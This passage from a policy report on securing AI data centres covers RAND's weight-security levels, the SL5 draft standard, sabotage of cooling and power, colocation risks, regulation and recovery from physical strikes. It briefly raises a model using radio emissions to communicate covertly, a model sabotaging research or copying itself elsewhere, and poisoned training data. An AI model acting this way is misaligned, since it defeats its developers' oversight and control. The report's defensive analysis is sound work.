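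Cheaper attempts matter even if each one is no more likely to succeed. Suppose that an attacker can afford ten attempts and each has a 1 percent chance of getting in. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

If AI cuts the cost of each attempt by nine-tenths, the same budget pays for a hundred attempts instead of ten, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 63 percent. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so the real increase would be smaller if the defender learned from the failed ones.

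### Five levels of attacker

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined each security level by the attackers that level should withstand.

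| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Fewer people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
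| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how high a priority the attacking state gives the operation. A leading state might run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, saying that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop them.

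In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a capable state. Little public evidence is available to settle this, because successful operations of this kind usually stay secret.

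RAND designed the scale to rate protection against the theft of weights, and explicitly left out attacks on a model's integrity or availability. A company could reach a high level on the original scale and still be easy to sabotage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since adapted the scale to research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because a person can share one in a short conversation.

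### What the SL5 draft requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology in California. About a hundred technical specialists took part. Its acknowledgements list senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, who do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

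The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and whatever access its government has built up over decades. The main system it aims to protect is the internal network of an AI company whose models can do most of its research. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, and adds them to a widely used American government catalogue of security controls.

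**Network isolation.** The protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Only approved and signed code can run in these enclaves, and programmers cannot work interactively on the machines. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility.

A hardware device also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit a second. Copying them out would take

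2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 16 million seconds

or about 185 days, even if the thief had control of every computer in the enclave. But the limit also applies to legitimate output. If the enclave needs 100 megabits a second to do its job, the same file could leave in under two days. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and they have not yet chosen a limit.

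**Physical security.** The draft borrows from the American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The protected areas have no windows, and the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Staff enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Wireless devices are banned.

Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are doing. Cabinets holding the most sensitive models therefore need shielding that cuts the power of these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. The shielding also guards against a model that deliberately uses such signals to communicate.

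**Personnel.** Every job falls into one of five sensitivity levels, and only staff at the highest may enter a protected area without an escort. Two authorised people must always be present. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights. Staff fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level.

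A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and laws in some American states may restrict how it monitors them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore doubt that private vetting is good enough to keep out a state's agents. They have good reason to, since a mole installed Stuxnet at Natanz.

**Hardware supply chain.** Buyers should use several suppliers where they can, inspect critical parts, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The accelerators should prove their identity through attestation, reject unsigned code, encrypt the data they exchange and keep their memory private even from the server they sit in. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, some of this protection depends on the server's main processor, and chipmakers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. Designers have to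 build in these features before production, so a developer that wants them in 2029 must ask for them years earlier.

**Screening incoming data.** All data from outside goes first to a separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned training data and other malicious content. People then review what the software flags. For a training set of 100 trillion tokens, a filter that flagged only a tenth of one percent would produce 100 billion tokens to review. Somebody reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 40 million, so reading all of it would take

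100 billion ÷ 40 million = 2,500 people a full year

The draft lets companies review a sample instead, which is the only realistic option. Thiergart and colleagues also admit that no existing detector is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

**Monitoring.** The security team watches for unusual traffic, keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter, and tests whether it can smuggle data out itself. It combines technical warnings with information from managers and the personnel department, because some insiders are openly unhappy at work before they do harm. It also records which version of the detection software checked each piece of data, so it can recheck old data when the software improves.

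### A standard that nobody meets yet

The biggest technical question in the draft is whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a capable state. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but they are unsure this is enough to protect model weights. For now, large transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

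Certification is also a weak point, because the company's own security chief decides whether a facility meets the standard. The draft leaves open whether this "provides meaningful security assurance", and an outside investor or government would have good reason to doubt it, since the company benefits from being certified. The first version also has no measures specifically against a company's own AI systems, although it treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider.

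No AI data centre is publicly known to meet the standard. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a determined state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5. The team is still building mock data centres to test its ideas, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team hopes that by 2028 or 2029 companies will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

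### Guarding secrets can make sabotage easier

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre is an excellent defence against theft, because a thief has to get terabytes out. It gives no protection against a poisoned document or a malicious instruction to the cooling system, since a saboteur may need to send in only a few kilobytes.

Some measures that stop a thief could help a saboteur. The table's middle column gives each measure's purpose according to the RAND report or the SL5 draft, and the last column gives its possible drawback.

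| Measure | How it prevents theft | How it could help a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping few copies of the weights | There are fewer places to guard | There are fewer copies to destroy |
| Encryption keys with no recovery method | Nobody can steal a spare key | Destroying the key makes the weights useless |
| Chips that erase secrets when someone tampers with them | The thief gets nothing | Setting off the sensor could stop the work |
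| Escorts for outside engineers | Strangers cannot plant a device unseen | Repairs take longer after an attack |
| One facility for each enclave | Weights do not cross a long-distance link | One strike can stop the whole enclave |

RAND's SL5 measures put secrecy ahead of keeping systems running. If an important system fails, for example, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault. That makes sense if the worst outcome is a foreign government obtaining the model's weights, but less sense for a military that needs the model to keep working during a war.

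Thiergart and colleagues include integrity and availability among their aims, and let companies choose stricter building rules if they are worried about sabotage as well as theft. A company can also set up enclaves at several sites and send copies of its weights between them on encrypted drives. But it could not move a training run to an ordinary cloud provider, because the replacement would need the same shielding, guards and vetted staff.

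### Power, cooling and building controls

A data centre's operational technology receives less attention than its servers, partly because the companies that rent the servers don't run it. An intruder who tampered with the cooling could force a shutdown or make the accelerators overheat, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq. WilmerHale describes a similar attack in October 2026, in which attackers took over the refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, so the shops had to throw away stock.

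AI servers would leave operators much less time to react. Suppose a cabinet draws 100 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. If the loop can no longer get rid of heat, the water warms by

100,000 watts ÷ (100 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per °C) ≈ 0.24 °C per second

The temperature would rise by 30 degrees in about two minutes. Accelerators normally slow down or switch off before they are damaged, so the most likely result is an interrupted training run. The danger is greater if the attacker has also disabled the alarms or the automatic shutdown.

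Separate networks make this harder. Office computers are exposed to email, websites and careless users. If those computers share a network with the pumps, an intruder who steals one employee's password may be able to reach the pumps. This is the route the agencies feared Volt Typhoon would take. WilmerHale advises operators to separate the networks for power, cooling, building controls, physical security, fire safety, office systems and tenants' systems. An intruder who gets into one then has to break into the next.

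The separation is hard to maintain because equipment makers like to monitor and repair their products remotely. WilmerHale recommends turning remote access off by default. When a supplier needs it, the operator should approve each session, limit its length and record what happens. Operators should also test whether the site can run safely with no outside connection before an attack forces them to disconnect, because equipment such as a pump may need online authorisation from its manufacturer to run.

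Spare equipment helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the equipment it backs up. Two cooling systems with the same firmware can have the same flaw, and two power lines from one substation can fail together. Operators therefore need to look for shared weaknesses as well as count their backups.

The SL5 draft includes no detailed requirements for cooling or power controls, so a company could follow it closely and still leave its pumps exposed. It lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire systems among its open questions. Later versions are meant to incorporate more of the existing government standards.

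*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. It describes parts made in China as especially risky, but products from elsewhere can be compromised too. A supplier's home country may matter less than whether the supplier can change the equipment after delivery. A Chinese transformer with no network connection is probably less dangerous than an American-assembled controller that downloads its software from China.

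WilmerHale tells builders to ask who designs, programs, updates and services each item, as well as who makes it. Executive Order 14421 may restrict some foreign equipment for the American high-voltage grid, depending on the equipment, its foreign connections and decisions by the Department of Energy. It excludes local distribution networks. The US Commerce Department drafted a broader restriction on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres. The Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid provoking China after the dispute over rare earths, according to Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*.

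### Insiders and neighbours

An employee with a valid pass can get around many of these defences. A state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or help its own agent get a job. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, yet Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind had planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

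The most useful defence is to give fewer people access to the model's weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the number with access should be in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. A company can avoid part of this disagreement by having researchers query the model through a narrow interface, which lets them use it without being able to copy it.

Rivals could also get close to an AI developer's servers by renting the racks next to them. Sara Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has worked as an AI engineer for the US government, gave this warning in an article that the legal and security website Lawfare published on 10 September 2026. They are concerned about *colocation*, in which several companies rent space in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections.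 An American developer's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company that must obey China's intelligence laws.

Locked cabinets, cameras and entry logs are supposed to keep the tenants apart. But contractors constantly replace servers, and Shah and Feldman think that a contractor with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component. A neighbouring tenant would also be well placed to carry out a *side-channel attack*, which uses a machine's radio emissions or power consumption to work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks.

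The danger is greatest in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for scarce space and landlords rarely reveal who their other tenants are. But Shah and Feldman give no example of a tenant attacking its neighbour. Their nearest case is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which American officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance of the base.

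They also say an American company could be training its most advanced models beside a Chinese tenant. This seems unlikely at the frontier, where developers train at enormous sites with one or a few users. Their figures put colocation at more than 90 percent of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, which suggests that most of these buildings are fairly small. The warning applies better to smaller developers, and to finished models that companies run abroad to be closer to their customers. A copy stolen from one of those sites is as useful to a rival as one stolen from the site where the model was trained.

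Shah and Feldman advise tenants, at a minimum, to find out who their neighbours are. A tenant with valuable models could also rent a separate room, bring its own guards and insist on approving every contractor. This would cost more, and a small customer in a crowded market may struggle to get a landlord to agree.

### What governments require

IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 experts and concluded that AI data centres are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers. Companies are likely to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, much of which falls on national security and on other firms. It makes four recommendations:

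- Governments should develop a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and later adding protection against states. In the United States this would be a job for NIST, the federal standards agency.
- They should pay for research on neglected problems, such as side-channel attacks and tampering with hardware. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could appoint two programme managers for this.
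- AI companies and governments should share information about attacks and near misses. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the hacker had no connection to a foreign government.
- Governments should find out which important components come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

The SL5 draft partly answers the first recommendation, but it is private and voluntary, and it starts with the hardest level. The United States has moved further from meeting the fourth recommendation since the Commerce Department's restriction was shelved.

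The United States regulates data centre security through overlapping laws on investment, data, exports and supply chains rather than a single set of rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign investments, including some minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to technical information, and certain property deals near military bases. The Justice Department restricts access to sensitive data by people and companies linked to countries of concern, and export rules require companies to check who uses advanced chips.

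These rules mostly concern who may own, supply or use a data centre, and do not amount to a general requirement to keep out a state's hackers. Two earlier American measures came closer to that. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, and a January 2025 rule set conditions for storing certain model weights, including separate servers. Shah and Feldman describe both as effectively dead.

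The EU imposes more direct duties. Its NIS2 cybersecurity directive may require data-centre operators, cloud companies and firms that manage other companies' systems to control their security risks and report serious incidents. An operator must send a first notice soon after learning of an incident and later report its severity, cause and remedy, according to Mondaq. The directive covers many kinds of digital service, so it is not a standard for protecting frontier AI from a hostile state.

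Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation entitles them to more government support in an emergency but did not itself create new security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed such duties for larger data centres.

A standard also needs someone to enforce it. RAND researchers who studied nuclear, chemical and health-care security found that successful systems combine clear requirements with capable leadership, independent checks and penalties. An SL5 certificate signed by the company's own security chief guarantees only clear requirements.

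### The price, and the objection that it slows research

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars. This is the only published figure for the whole project among these proposals. It includes the data centre itself, so it does not show how much the security would add. By Clancy and Naugle's figures, an ordinary frontier data centre such as New Carlisle already costs that much.

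He suggests starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train large new ones. The government would then own the full-scale facilities, and companies would help operate them. He thinks the preparatory work across hardware, software, staff and buildings would take two to three years if several agencies made it a priority.

Many researchers would object that such security slows them down. RAND's experts argued most about the measures likely to harm productivity and collaboration. On an isolated network, a programmer cannot simply download a useful tool. Inside a weight enclave, even a small correction to a training program must pass testing and be signed before it can run.

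Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If a security check had added an hour to each interruption, the run would have lost more than 17 days. The real delay would be much smaller, because most restarts need no new code, but even a few slow approvals would matter to a company racing its competitors. Neither Nevo nor the SL5 draft estimates how much time such checks would add.

Nevo replies that companies can prepare for SL5 by developing the technology now and imposing the restrictions only when a model becomes important enough to national security. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for companies' security chiefs, adds that waiting to prepare could hurt productivity more, because engineers would then have to use whatever the company could put together in a hurry. The SL5 draft also limits the disruption by allowing quick experiments outside the weight enclaves.

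This is a good answer for buildings and chips. Shielding a new hall or asking Nvidia for a security feature costs money but takes little of a researcher's time, and is difficult or impossible to do later. It is weaker for the daily restrictions, which will slow research whenever they begin. Companies will be tempted to keep postponing them, especially if a competitor has not adopted them. Nevo recognises this problem and wants the government to be able to require or reward stronger security. An American requirement would remove a company's disadvantage against American competitors, but not against Chinese ones.

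## How can computing survive the loss of a site?

Guards, isolated networks and vetted staff can't stop a missile, so an operator also has to plan for losing a whole site. After such a loss, it may have to restore a service, recover data and replace computing capacity. These are separate tasks, and replacing capacity usually takes by far the longest.

*Restoring a service* means getting it working again for users, on whatever machines are available. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing company, moved to other Amazon regions overnight after Iran's strikes in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. *Recovering data* means getting the stored information back. A service can return without its data, like an email account that works but has an empty inbox. Customers with no copy of their data outside Amazon's Bahrain region could not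 recover it, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from the database company MongoDB. *Replacing capacity* means buying, installing and powering new machines.

Companies set recovery targets for services and data. AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* defines the *recovery time objective* as the longest acceptable delay before a service returns. The *recovery point objective* is the longest acceptable time since the last usable copy of the data. A shop that copies its orders abroad every hour and keeps standby servers there might be back in ten minutes but lose up to an hour of orders. AWS notes that shorter targets cost more.

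Neither target covers the destroyed machines, because cloud customers normally assume that the provider has more elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for a taxi app but much less so for a company training a large AI model.

### Availability zones and a shared enemy

Amazon designs the availability zones within a region so that no single power cut, flood, fire, earthquake or tornado should affect two of them. It puts them up to about 100 km apart and gives each its own power and network connections, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*.

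Amazon keeps these sites close together because it copies data between them *synchronously*. A bank transfer, for example, counts as finished only once both sites have stored it. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 1 ms to travel 100 km and back, but about 48 ms to travel between Dubai and Frankfurt and back. Waiting that long for every change would make many databases too slow, so copies on other continents usually run slightly behind and would lack the newest changes if the original site burned down.

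Amazon's list of hazards does not include war. In 2020 Amazon's infrastructure chief, Peter DeSantis, claimed that Google and Microsoft guaranteed less distance between sites than Amazon did, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*. He was promoting his own product, and even Amazon's spacing offers little protection against a drone that can fly more than 1,000 km.

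According to AWS's public log of the Gulf outage, its main storage service carried on normally when one UAE zone lost power on 1 March, because engineers had built it to survive the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later a second zone went down, and many attempts to save or read data began to fail. Machines in the third zone kept running, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. The outage also disrupted the control panel and command-line tools, which customers needed to move their work elsewhere.

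Amazon posted its first notices about the second UAE zone and the damaged Bahrain zone three minutes apart. A customer in the UAE with a backup in Bahrain, over 400 km away in another country, might have thought the two copies were well separated. Amazon's estimate of the repair time in the UAE grew from hours to "at least a day" and then to several months. In Bahrain, customers who waited for repairs wasted weeks when they could still have copied their data out.

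A simple calculation shows why extra sites helped so little. Suppose that an operator has a 5 percent chance of losing each of two sites in a given year, from unrelated causes. The chance of losing both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that an enemy's campaign destroys both. However good the operator's fire doors are, the risk of losing both cannot fall below 2 percent. Together, the two dangers give

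0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%

The table extends this to other arrangements, on the assumption that the campaign destroys every site in the region and that each site outside it has only the ordinary 5 percent risk.

| Where the copies are | Chance of losing all, accidents only | Chance of losing all, with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 6.9% |
| Two sites in one region | 0.25% | 2.2% |
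| Three sites in one region | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Two in the region, one out of the enemy's reach | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A third site in the same region barely reduces the risk, while a site beyond the enemy's reach cuts it to about a twentieth. Operators therefore need to consider which sites one enemy could hit, as well as how far apart the sites are.

### Saving a training run

Ordinary cloud services can move to another site because each customer needs only a few common machines. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, and few places have that many linked together. Some services could move to smaller data centres near their users, but Mint notes that these centres cannot replace the clusters needed to train advanced models.

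Developers protect a run with *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model and everything else needed to continue training it. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips and the developer sends a checkpoint to another site every hour. Losing the first site destroys at most

100,000 chips × 1 hour = 100,000 chip-hours

of work. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that work is worth $200,000. The hardware is worth vastly more. Clancy and Naugle's figures for New Carlisle come to about $51,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, so a site with 100,000 of them would cost about $5 billion to replace.

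The run also can't resume without comparable hardware. If 45 days of training remain and the developer can find only 10,000 similar chips, finishing will take at least 450 days. By then competitors may have released several better models.

Checkpoints need a good connection, because the developer must save the running averages that guide training as well as the weights. This can take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Sending that much every hour requires

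14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 31 gigabits per second

A large data centre can manage this easily, but the SL5 draft would forbid it because it allows such transfers only on encrypted drives. If a courier took one drive a day, the developer's maximum loss would rise to 2.4 million chip-hours. That is still small compared with losing the hardware, so the security rule seems worth following here.

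### Spreading the machines out

Dispersal limits how much one attack can destroy. The UAE originally planned to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. It will now probably build a network of data centres across the country instead, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six anonymous sources. The first phase, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, is going ahead near an air base that hosts American troops. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timetable.

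Smaller sites suit finished models, which can run as many separate copies. They suit training less well, though the need for a single site is weakening. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could work on the same model. Spreading a run over two sites leaves half the chips if one burns, but it also gives the run two places where something can go wrong. With a 5 percent risk at each, the chance of losing at least one is

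1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Each site needs its own guards, grid connection and air defence, and the link between the sites also needs protection. Dispersing sites within the UAE still leaves all of them within Iran's range. Placing data centres in remote areas, which some people also propose as a way to stabilise deterrence, would mainly reduce the danger to neighbours.

Survivors of an attack need room for the displaced work. On the first day of the Gulf outage, Amazon warned that extra demand in the undamaged zones could delay customers who wanted new machines. If an operator has *N* equal sites and wants to keep all its work going after losing *k* of them, it can normally use at most

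(*N* − *k*) ÷ *N*

of its total capacity. With three sites, it must keep a third idle to survive losing one and two-thirds idle to survive losing two. On hardware worth $30 billion, an idle third is $10 billion of equipment earning nothing. Developers are more likely to use the spare chips for research or low-priority jobs that they can stop in an emergency. This is much cheaper, provided that the chips are suitable and somebody has decided beforehand whose work stops.

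### Nets, interceptors and bunkers

Mint notes that existing physical security standards for data centres mainly concern intruders and unauthorised access, not attacks from the air. Cheap defences include nets that catch drones and equipment that jams their navigation, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Jamming does little against drones that navigate without outside signals, and nets won't stop a ballistic missile.

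Interceptors can stop more, but a large attack may overwhelm them. Suppose that a defence stops each drone 90 percent of the time and 20 drones arrive. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If the defenders can fire twice at each drone, and the second shot is as reliable as the first, the chance falls to about 18 percent, but they may need up to 40 interceptors for one attack. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* reports that data centres rank below oil refineries and desalination plants for protection. This is understandable in a country that relies on desalination for its drinking water.

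Blast-resistant concrete can protect servers from a nearby explosion, and an underground hall can survive some direct hits. But cooling equipment and power lines usually remain outside, where an attacker can still destroy them.

CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, an opinion article by Kenny Huang, who chairs Taiwan's internet address registry, argues that stable underground temperatures would help with cooling. They might for a small bunker, but a 1-gigawatt site turns nearly all its electricity into heat, about 86 trillion joules a day. That is enough to warm about 4 million cubic metres of rock by 10 °C. The rock would soon be too warm to help much, and the operator would still need cooling equipment on the surface.

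UAE officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. This is a better use of a bunker than housing a training cluster, because the systems that store such data may need far less power.

An owner can use the expected loss from an attack to estimate how much to spend on protection. If a $30 billion site has a 1 percent chance of destruction each year, the expected loss is $300 million a year. A defence that halves the risk is therefore worth up to about $150 million a year to the owner, before counting lost business. Neither G42 nor Humain, a Saudi AI company, has given details of its new protections, so outsiders cannot compare the real costs with such a figure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that hardening makes the economics of building in the Gulf "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain".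 Before the war, he had opposed putting American AI data centres there. More than $100 billion of projects have generally continued despite the added costs.

### Power, spare parts and insurance

Independent power helps if an attacker hits the grid and not the site. Most data centres have diesel generators, but a 1-gigawatt site would burn through fuel very quickly. At about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, it would need

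24 million kWh ÷ 4 = 6 million litres a day

or some 200 tanker loads. Operators of such sites may therefore do better to keep generators for essential services and for shutting down safely, and to pause training. A gas plant next door can run for longer but relies on its pipeline. Generators also can't help when the building itself is on fire. In the UAE, the fire department switched off the data centre's generators along with its mains supply.

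Transformers, which convert high-voltage electricity for local use, are among the hardest parts to replace. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in 2025, so an operator with intact servers could be without full power for more than two years. A spare with the right voltage and capacity cuts the wait to the time needed to move and install it. The operator should store it away from the transformers it might replace. Operators can keep spare pumps, switchgear and network equipment in the same way, but a full set of spare accelerators would amount to buying a second data centre.

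Insurance pays for losses but doesn't prevent them. EnterpriseAM reports a sharp rise in insurance costs in the Gulf. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A payout doesn't move the owner up the queue for chips or transformers, so it may keep a company from bankruptcy but still leave it losing customers.

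### When the law keeps data at home

*Data-localisation laws* require companies or public bodies to keep certain information inside the country. Governments pass them to protect citizens' privacy and keep the data within reach of their own courts and police. But in a war, these laws can leave every copy of the data within range of one enemy.

Ukraine dealt with this problem just in time. Its laws had restricted the government's use of public cloud services, but parliament changed them about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Within days Amazon began delivering suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials filled and sent out of the country. By the end of the year Amazon held more than 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data from ministries, universities and companies. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit connection would take

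10^16 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 8 million seconds

or about three months without interruption, so it made sense to carry some of it. Microsoft later reported that Russia had aimed one of its early cruise missiles at a government data centre.

The UAE changed its rules on bank data only after the strikes had done damage. Nine days after the first strike, Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank was giving banks short-term permission to move some data abroad, and that no other Gulf country had loosened its rules. The central bank decided each case separately and named no preferred countries, according to Unlock Blockchain. Banks had asked for permission to use foreign recovery sites as a precaution. Emergency permission helps only if a bank's systems are still running, because the bank cannot move its data if the only copy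 is in a hall without power.

Huang proposes an international "Data Emergency Shelter Protocol" that would let companies temporarily move encrypted data to agreed safe havens during a conflict. He overstates the legal obstacle in Europe, because the article of EU data protection law he cites mainly concerns demands from foreign courts and authorities, and the law allows transfers abroad under certain safeguards. His proposal makes more sense for countries with strict data localisation rules, especially if companies can send copies before a war starts.

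Encryption makes storing data abroad easier to accept, because the owner can keep the keys at home. But the keys then need a safe copy too. The host country could also seize the servers or block access to them. Estonia reduced this risk in 2017 by agreeing with Luxembourg on a "data embassy", whose servers have protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were exploring similar arrangements when the war began, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026).

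The same article quotes the consultant Jesse Marks, who recommends contracts that let critical AI systems move to allied countries "within minutes of a disruption". This is feasible for a trained model if the allied country already has a copy of its weights and enough free accelerators. A contract is much less useful if the provider promises only to find capacity when needed, because other customers affected by the same attack will be looking for it too.

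## When is interference with digital systems lawful?

When an operator loses a site to an attack, its government has to decide whether the attack was legal, because that affects how the government may respond. The answer depends first on whether the two countries are at war. In peacetime, the UN Charter and customary international law (rules that states follow because they believe they must) protect each state from interference by others. In an armed conflict, the two sides may destroy each other's military targets, but *international humanitarian law*, also called the law of armed conflict, limits what they may attack and how.

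### The peacetime rules

*Sovereignty* is a state's authority over its own territory. *Non-intervention* forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. The UN Charter bans the *use of force*, and lets a state defend itself by force only against an *armed attack*. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The US government holds instead that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

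| Case | Breach of sovereignty? | Illegal intervention? | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government orders a supplier to stop sales | Usually not | Probably not | No | No |
| Hackers secretly degrade a training run | Disputed | Only if it amounts to coercion | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| Hackers destroy cooling equipment | Yes, for states that accept the rule | Only if it amounts to coercion | Probably | Only if the harm is grave |

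An order to stop sales to a rival state is usually legal. Delegates drafting the UN Charter in 1945 rejected a proposal to extend its ban on force to economic pressure, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo did not breach the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans, and China filed a complaint under them about American chip controls in December 2022, but the rules contain an exception for national security. The American controls are easier to criticise when they apply to a Dutch or Taiwanese company, because the United States is giving orders to firms in another country.

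Degrading a training run breaks no equipment, so few lawyers would call it a use of force. It might still be prohibited intervention, which requires coercion. The argument that it is coercive is fairly strong if the run belongs to a government weapons programme and the attacker wants to change that government's policy. It is much weaker if the run belongs to a private company training a shopping assistant.

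Destroying cooling equipment by hacking has much the same result as destroying it with a small bomb, and many governments would treat the two alike. Such a hack would probably be an armed attack if it started a fire that killed people, but not if it only forced a shutdown. States have been reluctant to test these limits. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has officially said so, according to *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute post by law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen.

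### Can hacking breach sovereignty by itself?

Governments agree that states have sovereignty, but they disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves no force or coercion can break the law just by intruding on it. Britain said in 2021 that sovereignty is a general principle that does not create an extra rule for cyber operations. The Pentagon's top lawyer came close to that position in 2020, when he said that state practice did not support a general ban on uninvited operations in another country's networks.

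France takes nearly the opposite view and regards any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach of its sovereignty. The African Union, which has 55 members, went further in 2024 and declared even harmless unauthorised access unlawful. China also insists that sovereignty is binding online.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study organised by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, reports that most of its experts agreed that hacking breaches sovereignty when it causes physical damage. They could not agree about operations that only alter data or make a program run differently, as happens in a sabotaged training run.

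The dispute also affects whether pre-positioning is lawful. Under the African Union's view, Volt Typhoon's hackers broke the law by entering American networks. The United States would find it harder to argue this because its own lawyer has taken a conflicting position.

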